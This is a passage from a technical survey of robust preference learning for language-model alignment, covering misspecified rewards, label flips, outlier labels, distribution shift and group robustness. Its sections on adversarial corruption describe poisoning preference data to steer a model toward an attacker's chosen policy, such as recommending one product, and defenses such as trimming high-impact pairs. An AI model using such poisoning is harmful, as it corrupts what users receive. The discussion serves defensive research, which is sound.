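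The training experiments are less informative about the cause. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4o preferred the method's outputs to those of seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. Xu and colleagues attribute these gains to a misspecified reference policy, but the experiments didn't vary how wrong that policy was. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue dataset, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO. A version with a more general preference model did best on HH's own prompts.

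### Less variance around the same wrong answer

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the reward model even though it may be misspecified, and try to learn it from fewer comparisons. They first fit a more flexible auxiliary model of preferences. Then they train the reward model, or a DPO policy, on a loss with three parts:

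1. The usual loss on the observed labels.
2. Minus the loss that the auxiliary model would expect on the same pairs.
3. Plus the loss that the auxiliary model would expect on new pairs sampled from the reference policy.

If the reference policy is known, the last two parts cancel on average, so the loss still has the same minimizer when data are unlimited. With finite data, they remove noise that comes from which pairs happened to be in the dataset. This noise matters when the reward model is misspecified because the best fit on one pair conflicts with the best fit on another, as in the cycle. The method has no asymptotic advantage if the reward model is correctly specified, because the same reward then fits every pair, or if the reference policy always gives the same response.

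Ye and colleagues show that the expected suboptimality is approximately a fixed misspecification term plus a variance term. Their method reduces only the variance term. In the 70% cycle with equally frequent pairs, it would still converge to three equal rewards, but the random differences between them before convergence would be smaller. On the HH dataset, judges preferred the method's responses to the baselines' in 77% to 81% of comparisons.

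## Random, sparse and adversarial errors in the labels

Labelers who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly still sometimes pick the worse answer. Corruption means errors beyond those the model accounts for. *RE-PO* (2026) lists annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise, and low-effort or adversarial feedback among the sources of such errors.

Agreement rates between labelers do not separate corruption from ordinary disagreement. OpenAI reported that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time. Two independent labelers who each prefer the better answer with probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore consistent with an uncorrupted dataset in which every pair has $p=0.84$, a reward difference of about 1.65. It is equally consistent with a dataset in which every pair has an obviously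 better answer and labelers accidentally pick the wrong one 16% of the time. Collecting more labels on the same pair would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the better answer wins 84% of the time.

Comparing several pairs reveals more. If each label flips with probability $q$, the observed preference probability is

$$\tilde p=(1-q)\,p+q\,(1-p),$$

which never exceeds $1-q$, however large the reward difference. Flips also stop log-odds from adding up. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and $q=0.1$. The observed log-odds are 1.42 for A over B and for B over C, but 2.05 for A over C instead of 2.83.

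However, we cannot tell the cause from this mismatch alone. The previous section described a pool in which 70% of labelers had one taste and 30% had the opposite taste. Their labels look almost the same as those of a unanimous group with a flip rate of 30%, so correcting for flips would erase the minority's opinion. Asking the same people again could distinguish the two cases, since people with the minority taste would repeat their answer, while someone who had answered carelessly usually would not.

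### Random flips at a known rate

Uncorrected label flips shrink the estimated reward differences. In the example with two presidential answers, a flip rate of 30% lowers the observed preference for the better answer from 88% to 65%, so the usual estimate of the reward difference tends to 0.63 instead of 2. The better answer still scores higher, but at $\beta=1$ the tuned policy gives it 32% of the time instead of 65%.

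Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. Let $f$ be the fitted reward of the response labeled as preferred minus that of the other, and let $\ell(f)=-\log\sigma(f)$ be the usual loss. We want a loss $g$ whose average over the random flip equals the loss on the clean label. This must hold whichever response the clean label favors, which gives two equations:

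$$(1-q)\,g(f)+q\,g(-f)=\ell(f),\qquad (1-q)\,g(-f)+q\,g(f)=\ell(-f).$$

Multiplying the left equation by $1-q$ and the right one by $q$, then subtracting, gives

$$g(f)=\frac{(1-q)\,\ell(f)-q\,\ell(-f)}{1-2q}.$$

To check that this is unbiased, we substitute it into the left equation:

$$\frac{(1-q)^2\ell(f)-q(1-q)\ell(-f)+q(1-q)\ell(-f)-q^2\ell(f)}{1-2q}=\ell(f),$$

because $(1-q)^2-q^2=1-2q$. The same correction works for DPO and for a separate reward model.

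Since $\ell(-f)=\ell(f)+f$, the corrected loss also equals $\ell(f)-\frac{q}{1-2q}f$. The correction therefore adds the same push toward every label. This push is wrong for flipped labels, but most labels are not flipped, so on average it restores the missing reward difference.

The correction adds noise. It has the same effect as replacing each 0-or-1 label $t$ with $(t-q)/(1-2q)$. The new label has the right average, but its two possible values are $1/(1-2q)$ times as far apart as the original ones. For linear rewards the curvature of the loss does not change, so the proof of the estimation lemma still works, with the error bound multiplied by $1/(1-2q)$. The number of comparisons needed is multiplied by the square of that factor, which is 1.6 at $q=0.1$, about 6 at $q=0.3$ and 25 at $q=0.4$.

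These figures compare upper bounds. For a single pair, we can compute exactly how many times more labels flips require in the limit of many labels, and this factor is often higher than the bounds suggest. At $q=0.3$, evenly matched responses need 6.25 times as many labels as without flips, responses whose rewards differ by 2 need 13.5 times as many, and responses whose rewards differ by 5 need about 200 times as many. Clean labels on a lopsided pair hardly vary, so flips add much more noise than was there before.

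The corrected loss also has no minimum on a single label, because it keeps falling as $f$ grows. A network that can fit every label separately could therefore lower the loss without bound. With 100 labels on the presidential pair and $q=0.3$, there is about an 18% chance that at least 70 favor the better answer, in which case the estimated difference is infinite. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theorem by limiting the size of the weights.

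Their bound on suboptimality falls as $1/\sqrt n$ if the comparisons vary in every feature direction, but otherwise contains a term that falls only as $n^{-1/4}$. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) proves the $1/\sqrt n$ rate without requiring the comparisons to vary in this way. Both results for DPO still require the data to cover every policy in the class.

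Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward and 40% of the labels flipped. The corrected loss gave an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while uncorrected DPO gave 0.88. With a separate reward model, the correction raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94. The task was easy, since they had removed pairs with similar scores and flipped labels exactly as the theory assumes.

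They also tested conservative DPO, an earlier heuristic with the loss $(1-q)\ell(f)+q\,\ell(-f)$. It scored 0.83, lower than uncorrected DPO. It effectively applies the flips a second time, which would shrink the estimated difference in the presidential example from 0.63 to 0.25.

### When the flip rate is unknown or varies between pairs

Developers know the flip rate exactly only if the flips are deliberate. Zhou and colleagues study one such case, randomized response, which flips each label with a fixed probability to protect the labeler's privacy. When the rate is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $q$ by cross-validation.

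A wrong guess of the flip rate can badly distort the estimated reward difference. If the true rate in the presidential example is 30% and the developer assumes 20%, the estimated difference tends to 1.12 instead of 2. If the developer assumes 35%, it tends to infinity. Accuracy on held-out labels is of little help in choosing $q$. With random flips, a model that is more accurate on clean labels is also more accurate on noisy ones, but $q$ mainly affects the size of the reward differences, and accuracy does not depend on that size.

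The flip rate may also depend on the responses. Labelers probably make more mistakes on two long technical answers than on two short ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair its own flip rate $q_i$, predicted by a logistic regression from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the model and their implicit rewards. (This is a different group from the one that developed the doubly robust estimate.) If $p_i$ is the fitted probability of the label without flips, the loss is

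$$-\log\big[(1-q_i)\,p_i+q_i\,(1-p_i)\big].$$

Chowdhury and colleagues reject this type of loss because it is a biased estimate of the clean loss. With unlimited data, the biased loss still has the right minimizer if the flip rates are correct and some reward function fits the clean preferences. When $q_i$ is above one half, it trains the model toward the response the label rejects, which a single flip rate below one half cannot do.

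The method alternates between updating the flip model and the policy. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy is consistent if the flip model is accurate, and that the flip model converges quickly if the policy already predicts clean preferences accurately. Neither theorem shows that the two can be learned together from a poor start. The data may also be insufficient to determine both. For example, an observed win rate of 65% fits a clean preference of 65% with no flips, 75% with a flip rate of 20%, or 88% with a flip rate of 30%. Only the flip model's restriction to a few features prevents it from treating any label as a flip.

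In their main tests, they flipped the label of every pair that a simulated noise model scored above a threshold. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels when 40% of the training labels were wrong.

| Model and dataset | DPO | Fixed-rate correction | Response-dependent correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
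| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

The fixed-rate correction did worse than plain DPO in three of the four tests, so correcting for the wrong kind of noise can be worse than not correcting at all. The new method's large gains are weaker evidence about real labelers, because Xu and colleagues gave their flip model only the length features, and length was one of the features that determined the simulated flips. Human mistakes may be much harder to predict. On UltraFeedback without added flips, the method raised Pythia's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was about the same as DPO's.

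### A few badly wrong labels

Instead of modeling why labels are wrong, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most of them are right. Each label gets its own offset $\delta_i$, which can explain a surprising choice without changing the reward. With $f_i$ for the fitted reward difference in favor of the label, they minimize

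$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[-\log\sigma(f_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|\Big].$$

The penalty keeps most offsets at exactly zero. For a fixed reward, the best offset is

$$\delta_i=\max\Big\{\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-f_i,\ 0\Big\},$$

so it is positive only when the model gives the label a probability below $1-\lambda$. The strength with which a label pulls on the reward is then $\lambda$. Under the usual loss, this pull is one minus the label's fitted probability. With $\lambda=0.7$, a label that the model considers 5% likely pulls with a strength of 0.7 instead of 0.95. With $\lambda=0.1$, the method limits the influence of every label with a fitted probability below 90%, including labels on evenly matched pairs.

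Their theorem covers finite sets of prompts and responses, with a separate reward for each of the $m$ prompt-response combinations. At most $s$ labels have nonzero true offsets, and both the offsets and the rewards are bounded. With $\lambda=1$ in the notation above, the squared error on the compared pairs satisfies, with high probability,

$$\|\hat r-r^*\|_\Sigma^2\ \le\ \frac{4}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{4s+C_0\,m}{n},$$

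where $C_0$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is again the smallest slope of the sigmoid, now over a range that includes the offsets. If $s$ is no larger than $m$, the rate is the same as with clean data. For the error to vanish, the number of outliers must grow more slowly than the sample. For example, 100 outliers in 10,000 labels could become 1,000 in a million, but not 10,000. A workforce that makes mistakes at a steady rate would not meet this condition.

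At $\lambda=1$, the formula sets every offset to zero, because no label has a fitted probability below zero. The estimator is then ordinary maximum likelihood, so the theorem shows that the standard method tolerates sufficiently rare outliers, not that the offsets help.

The evidence for the offsets is therefore experimental. On three simulated robot tasks with three types of label noise, the method had a higher average return than the standard loss in all but one setting, although the results of individual runs often overlapped. One type of noise made labelers choose more randomly between trajectories, which amounts to dividing all rewards by a constant. Those labels still follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the gains there did not come from removing corruption.

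Bukharin and colleagues also trained Llama-2 7B on two human preference datasets without adding errors. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the offset method's responses beat the starting model's in 64.1% of dialogues (59.9% for DPO) and 62.1% of summaries (57.7% for DPO). Each figure comes from 800 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gains over DPO are only suggestive. Filtering out pairs with small learned reward differences did about as well on summaries (62.6%) but worse on dialogue (55.1%), and took twice as much computation.

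The method flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude 3 agreed with flagged labels less often than with the rest. Bukharin and colleagues take this as evidence that the datasets contain noisy preferences. However, these percentages are not estimates of the corruption rate, because the share of flagged labels depends on $\lambda$ and a careful labeler who holds a minority preference would also produce unlikely labels. Claude would often side with the majority against such labels.

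### An adversary who changes a fixed share of the data

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) makes no assumption about how errors arise. An attacker inspects the whole dataset and then alters the labels, the features of the responses or both, in any way, for up to a share $\alpha$ of the comparisons. The guarantee must hold for the worst case, as with the uncertainty sets in the next section.

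More data cannot remove all of the resulting error. Suppose labelers prefer either A or B 52% of the time, and we want to know which. An attacker who can change 5% of the labels can make either case look like the other, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however many labels it has. In the presidential example, changing 5% of the labels can move the estimated difference to anywhere between 1.6 and 2.6.

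How the damage grows with $\alpha$ depends on coverage. With linear rewards, reversing label $i$ shifts the gradient of the average loss by $\pm z_i/n$, where $z_i$ is the pair's feature difference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, reversing $\alpha n$ labels shifts the gradient by at most $\sqrt\alpha$ in the norm used for the estimation lemma, which adds at most $2\sqrt\alpha/\gamma$ to the error on the data. An attacker does the most damage by concentrating on rare comparisons. If only 1% of the data involves a particular response, an attacker who can reverse 1% of the labels can reverse every label about that response.

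Uniform coverage rules this out because every feature direction appears in many comparisons. If the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is at least $\xi$, the attacker adds an error of order $\alpha/(\gamma\xi)$, which is proportional to $\alpha$ rather than $\sqrt{\alpha}$. Zhou and colleagues prove bounds of both kinds for attacks on labels. Without privacy noise, their estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood, so these bounds do not require a special loss. They conjecture that the $\alpha/\xi$ dependence is the best possible but prove only upper bounds.

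Attacks on the responses' features require more protection. Mandal and colleagues use trimmed maximum likelihood, which repeatedly refits the reward to the fraction $1-\alpha$ of comparisons that are most probable under the current reward. They then choose a policy with a corruption-robust reinforcement learning method, adding pessimism under the weaker coverage conditions. The table gives their bounds for $H$ steps and $d$ features when the dataset is large enough to make sampling error negligible. If each response is treated as a single action, $H=1$.

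| Coverage condition | Suboptimality, up to constants and logarithmic factors | Reduction when $\alpha$ falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: the data vary by at least $\xi$ in every feature direction | $\dfrac{H^3+\sqrt{Hd}}{\xi}\,\alpha^{1-o(1)}$ | about 40-fold |
| Relative condition number $\omega$: the data vary at least $1/\omega$ times as much as the target policy's comparisons in every direction | $\dfrac{H^2d}{\gamma}\sqrt{\omega\alpha}+H^{5/4}d^{3/4}(\omega\alpha)^{1/4}$ | 3- to 10-fold |
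| The previous condition, plus a limit $\nu$ on a stricter coverage ratio for the target policy | $\dfrac{\nu}{\gamma}\,H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt\alpha$ | 10-fold |

The middle row has a fourth root because the policy step returns only a policy and an estimate of its value. Under the stricter coverage condition, Mandal and colleagues can also estimate how the value changes with the reward, which improves the rate to a square root.

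With 4,096 features and 1% of the data altered, $d^{3/2}\sqrt\alpha$ is about 26,000, so these bounds are too loose to be useful for estimating the size of the error in a language model. The uniform bound also has a hidden factor that is exponential in the length of the feature vectors. Zhou and colleagues point out that the original version omitted the dependence on $\gamma$ because of an error in the proof. The July 2026 version includes the exponential factor in its theorem.

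The algorithm also needs $\alpha$, or at least an upper limit on it, as an input, because this determines how much data it trims. Trimming distorts the estimate when there is no attack. If 88 of 100 labelers prefer the better answer, the 12 dissenting labels are the least probable ones, and removing five of them raises the estimated difference from 1.99 to 2.53. If an attacker has reversed five of the 88 labels, trimming five labels raises the estimate from 1.59 to 1.93.

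### Defending DPO against label flips

An attacker may want a specific result, such as a model that recommends one product. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many comparisons an attacker must add to steer RLHF or DPO toward a chosen policy. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes defenses for DPO when an attacker reverses up to $K$ of $N$ labels.

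The defenses work for log-linear policies, where reversing a label shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. The length of that vector is the pair's impact score, $s_i=\beta\|z_i\|$. Reversing the label changes only the sign of $z_i$, so the defender can compute the score without knowing whether the label is correct.

Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those $K$ pairs but gives them less weight. Both methods aim only to limit the damage any reversed label could do, not to find the reversed labels.

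Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$th highest score. For any set of up to $K$ reversed labels, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{cost of removing clean data}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{effect of remaining flips}}.$$

Dividing this by the minimum curvature of the loss gives a bound on the distance between the attacked and clean parameters at every step of training. The KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of that distance. The guarantee holds only if training stays within a bounded region, the retained pairs vary in every direction that training can move the parameters, and the attacker reverses at most $K$ labels. If $K$ is a fixed share of $N$, the bound does not shrink as the dataset grows.

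The formula does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Without a defense, the gradient error is at most $\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^K s_{(j)}$, which is already part of the first term. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs have a score of 2, the rest have a score of 0.5, and $K=1{,}000$. Trimming reduces the worst effect of the flips from 0.2 to 0.056, but removing clean data could add as much as 0.25. Trimming helps if the removed pairs would have pushed the policy in roughly the same direction as the others. Yang and colleagues say their theorem does not rank the methods.

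Experiments with log-linear policies tested DPO and two defenses, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K, on 160,000 comparisons from the SHP dataset with 30% of the labels reversed. They measured the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean data. When the attacker reversed the labels with the highest impact scores, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack is the best case for Trim-K, which removes exactly the pairs that the attacker reversed. Against an attack designed to reach a target policy, Trim-K with a penalty on parameter changes had a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for DPO with the same penalty. When fewer labels were reversed, the defenses could do more harm than the attack. A policy close to the clean DPO policy also does not necessarily have a high true reward.

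### Comparing the three error models

| Error model | What it assumes | Does the error vanish as $n$ grows? | What developers must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Each label flips independently with the same probability $q<1/2$ | Yes, but the bound requires $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as much data | The flip rate |
| Sparse outliers | Any labels can be wrong, but their number $s$ is limited and the offsets are bounded | Yes, if $s/n$ goes to zero | Limits on the rewards for the theorem, and a well-chosen penalty in practice |
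| Adversarial changes | An attacker sees the data and alters up to a share $\alpha$ | No, the remaining error depends on $\alpha$ and coverage | An upper limit on the altered share for trimming, but not for maximum likelihood |

When a dataset contains more than one kind of error, the order in which they occur matters. Zhou and colleagues consider labels that are both flipped at random by randomized response and corrupted by an attacker. The corrected loss leaves the attack term in the bound unchanged if the attacker acts before the random flips. If the attacker acts afterward, the correction multiplies this term by $1/(1-2q)$, or 2.5 at a flip probability of $q=0.3$, because it amplifies the attacker's labels along with the genuine ones.

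## Guarding against a change in prompts or preferences after training

Even if every training label was correct, users may later ask about other subjects or want different things from an answer. Distributionally robust optimization prepares for this by minimizing the worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the training distribution $P_0$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

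Here $z$ is one comparison (a prompt, two responses and a label), $\ell$ is the logistic loss of a reward model or of DPO, and $D$ measures the distance between distributions. The distributions within the radius $\rho$ form the uncertainty set.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, separate three kinds of change by factoring the distribution of comparisons. If group $g$ makes up a share $\omega_g$ of users and $t$ is the label, then

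$$P(x,y,y',t)=\sum_g\omega_g\;P_g(x)\;P_g(y,y'\mid x)\;P_g(t\mid x,y,y').$$

- A prompt shift changes $P_g(x)$, as when people who mostly asked about politics start asking about medicine.
- A preference shift changes $P_g(t\mid x,y,y')$, as when the same people come to prefer shorter answers.
- A group shift changes the shares $\omega_g$, as when a model becomes popular in another country.

If the data don't record which group each user belongs to, a group shift looks like a preference shift. Suppose 70% of users always prefer A to B and 30% always prefer B. If these shares reverse, the pooled preference for A falls from 70% to 30%, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

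### What each uncertainty set allows

The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Suppose four equally likely training comparisons have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2, so the mean loss is 0.6. If the distribution can shift by a total variation distance of at most 0.1 and can include only these four comparisons, the worst case moves 0.1 of the probability from the comparison with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. This raises the mean loss by $0.1\times(1.2-0.2)$, to 0.7.

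In a KL set, the worst case multiplies each comparison's weight by $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1. A lower temperature $\tau$ corresponds to a larger radius. At a radius of 0.034 nats, $\tau=1.5$ and the mean is again 0.7, but every weight changes.

| Loss | Training weight | Worst case, total variation radius 0.1 | Worst case, KL radius 0.034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 15% | 18.5% |
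| 0.4 | 25% | 25% | 21.2% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 25% | 24.2% |
| 1.2 | 25% | 35% | 36.1% |

A Wasserstein set limits how far probability mass must move on average, so the comparisons themselves can change slightly. If the loss rises by 2 per unit of distance, moving every comparison by 0.05 also raises the mean loss to 0.7.

The sets differ most in how they treat prompts that never appeared in training. If 10% of future prompts are new, the total variation distance is 0.1 no matter how much they differ from the training prompts. The KL divergence is infinite, so no KL set contains this change. The Wasserstein distance is small if the new prompts resemble old ones, as paraphrases do.

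### Reweighting prompts

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation sets to make both two-stage RLHF and DPO more robust to a change in prompts. Each training step draws a small batch of comparisons, finds the weights within the total variation radius that make the loss largest, and updates the model on the weighted loss. The policy stage of RLHF does the same with prompts, giving more weight to those with a low KL-regularized reward. The method can only reweight prompts in the training data, so it prepares the model better for a new mix of those prompts than for unfamiliar ones.

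For linear rewards, they prove that about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps with batches of about $1/\epsilon^2$ comparisons bring the expected robust loss within order $\epsilon$ of its minimum. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes about 16 times as many comparisons in total. The result for DPO with log-linear policies is similar. Their theorem for the policy stage also assumes that every example in a batch keeps at least a fixed positive weight. This assumption fails once the radius reaches one divided by the batch size, because the worst case can then give an example zero weight.

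The reward models had 2 billion parameters and were trained on 400,000 comparisons. The table shows their accuracy, with standard errors over five runs, on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher.

| Radius | Average | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 72.3% ± 0.4 | 66.8% ± 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.7% ± 0.1 | 68.9% ± 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 72.9% ± 0.5 | 71.4% ± 1.6 |
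| 0.4 | 61.0% ± 4.0 | 52.1% ± 7.3 |
| 1.0 | 46.4% ± 8.7 | 44.7% ± 10.9 |

The best average gain is about as large as its standard error, and a radius of 0.4 seriously hurts performance. At a radius of 1.0, each update uses only the comparison with the highest loss in the batch.

Robust DPO tolerated larger radii. Its score rose from 61.1 to 64.4 on MT-Bench at a radius of 0.4, and from 69.2 to 70.6 on another unfamiliar dataset at 0.8. But its score on data like the training set also rose, from 60.9 to 64.5 at a radius of 1.0. Protection against a shift would normally lower that score, so the reweighting probably helped in some other way, perhaps by focusing training on comparisons the model had not yet learned. Mandal and colleagues say it is unclear why robust training should improve reasoning.

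### Sets over whole comparisons

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, put the uncertainty set around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. (This is a different group from those led by a Xu in earlier sections.) Their two methods are Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) and Kullback-Leibler DPO (KLDPO). Nobody has samples from the worst distribution in such a set, so both methods use approximations:

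$$\mathcal L_{\text{WDPO}}=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{KLDPO}}=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta),\quad w_i\propto e^{\ell(z_i;\theta)/\tau}.$$

WDPO penalizes a loss that changes quickly when the input changes slightly. The theory justifies this approximation for a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so it covers smaller shifts as the dataset grows. KLDPO fixes the temperature instead of the radius, so the radius changes during training as the losses change.

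The theorem covers log-linear policies with bounded weights. It also assumes that, under every distribution in the uncertainty set, the feature differences vary by at least $\lambda$ in every direction. With $d=4{,}096$ features and feature vectors no longer than 1, $\lambda$ cannot exceed $4/d\approx0.001$. The assumption also limits the radius of the uncertainty set. If the training distribution consisted of 10,000 equally likely comparisons, a KL set with a radius of 0.9 nats would contain distributions on fewer than 4,096 of them, and the feature differences under those distributions can't vary in every direction.

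Let $\hat\theta$ minimize the exact WDPO loss on $n$ comparisons, and let $\theta^{\mathrm W}$ minimize it with unlimited data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^{\mathrm W}\|^2\ \le\ \frac{K}{\beta^2\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $K$ is the largest possible loss and $\gamma$ is again the smallest slope of the sigmoid. The error itself therefore falls as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for plain DPO. KLDPO has the same rate, with a constant that is exponential in the largest loss.

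The slow rate comes from an indirect proof. For plain DPO, one can bound the noise in the gradient, as in the estimation lemma. The gradient of a worst-case loss has no such simple form, so Xu and colleagues first bound the error in the loss, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the squared distance from the minimizing parameters, so the squared parameter error is also of order $1/\sqrt n$.

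Sahu and Wells (2025) show in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* that robustness does not require this slow rate. Their method fits reward differences by least squares during online training. With Wasserstein and KL sets, its squared parameter error is of order $d/n$ up to logarithmic factors, under additional regularity conditions. They also point out a gap in the earlier proofs, which apply a bound for fixed parameters to parameters chosen from the data. Sahu and Wells claim the faster rate for WDPO and KLDPO as well in their introduction, but say in their discussion that the conditions have yet to be verified for the DPO loss.

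In the clearest test of WDPO and KLDPO, preferences changed in a known way. The training labels came from a reward that gave 90% of its weight to fear in the text and 10% to anger, and the evaluation gradually shifted weight toward anger. Plain DPO got much worse, while both robust methods stayed stable.

Their results on general benchmarks are harder to interpret. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 62% on instruction following and 3% on mathematics after training with plain DPO, and 75% and 24% with KLDPO at its best settings. But when Jian and Yang trained the same model with plain DPO and a similar data pipeline, it scored 75.4% and 19.5%. A weak baseline may therefore explain much of KLDPO's advantage. In their simulations with several shifts at once, WDPO was more accurate than DPO on one small model (84.2% vs. 82.6%) but less accurate on another (86.7% vs. 87.4%).

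*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies the same idea to spans within a response, which it reweights, and *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to preferences that no reward function can represent.

### Changing only the preference probabilities

A set over whole comparisons can put weight on prompts that hardly anyone would ask. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore leave the prompts and responses alone. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that labelers prefer the first response, and allows any probability $p$ with

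$$(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q),$$

which is a chi-squared set. The worst case moves $q$ by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ against the response that the model currently favors, stopping at 0 or 1. If $f$ is the implicit reward difference, this is the same as adding $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\,|f|$ to the expected DPO loss whenever $p$ stays between 0 and 1. The penalty discourages confidence most when labelers are divided. It requires no approximation and almost no extra computation. Kim and colleagues prove that this equivalence is exact, but they don't bound the number of comparisons needed.

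With $\rho=0.1$ and $q=0.7$, the worst-case probability is 0.555, and the best reward difference falls from 0.85 to 0.22. With the same $\rho$, the best difference is zero if $q$ is between about 0.35 and 0.65, so the method discards the preference.

Developers can estimate $q$ from several votes, an AI judge or a reward model. A single label gives $q=0$ or $q=1$. The set then contains only $q$ itself, so the method is plain DPO unless the labels are smoothed.

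Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback after mixing each preference probability with its opposite. The table shows win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, according to a reward model.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

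The largest radius lowers the score by 2.6 points when the labels are clean and raises it by 2.3 points when 60% are flipped. At that flip rate, the labels favor the worse response on average, and every $q$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The exact solution at $\rho=0.1$ then ignores the preferences and returns the reference policy. The gain therefore shows that keeping the reference policy is better than training on misleading labels. With no flipped labels, plain DPO scored higher than DPO-PRO at every radius when GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

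### Protecting the worst-off group

If the data record who gave each label, developers can minimize the loss of the group with the highest loss. The uncertainty set then contains every possible mix of the groups. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does this for DPO and a related method with a squared loss. Each step samples a comparison, multiplies its group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales the weights. It then updates the policy in proportion to the group's weight, so groups whose losses stay high gain influence.

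Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A with probability 0.88, and the other 10% prefer B with the same probability. Plain DPO gives a reward difference of about 1.4 in favor of A, with a loss of 0.39 for the majority and 1.46 for the minority. Minimizing the worst group's loss instead gives a difference of zero and a loss of 0.69 for both groups, which helps the minority but means the policy learns nothing about which answer to prefer.

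Ramesh and colleagues reduce this conflict by including the group in the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. The weights then matter mainly when some groups have less data or are harder to learn. They say their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

They tested the squared-loss version on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a 2-billion-parameter model. This version reduced the loss for the country where it was highest and narrowed the gap between countries. The preferred response was always the most popular answer in a country, so the method did not protect minorities within each country.

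TPO, short for tri-level preference optimization, gives each of the three shifts its own radius:

- For groups, it uses a total variation set around their training shares.
- For prompts, it uses a Wasserstein set. A few steps of gradient ascent find a small change to the prompt's embedding (its numerical representation) that raises the loss.
- For preferences, it lets each label flip with a probability of up to $\rho_S$, which adds $\rho_S\max(f,0)$ to the loss.

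Plain DPO pushes the reward difference on a single label toward infinity. The added term stops it at $\log\frac{1-\rho_S}{\rho_S}$, which is 4.6 for $\rho_S=0.01$ and 2.9 for $\rho_S=0.05$. When $f$ is positive, the resulting loss is the conservative DPO loss from the previous section.

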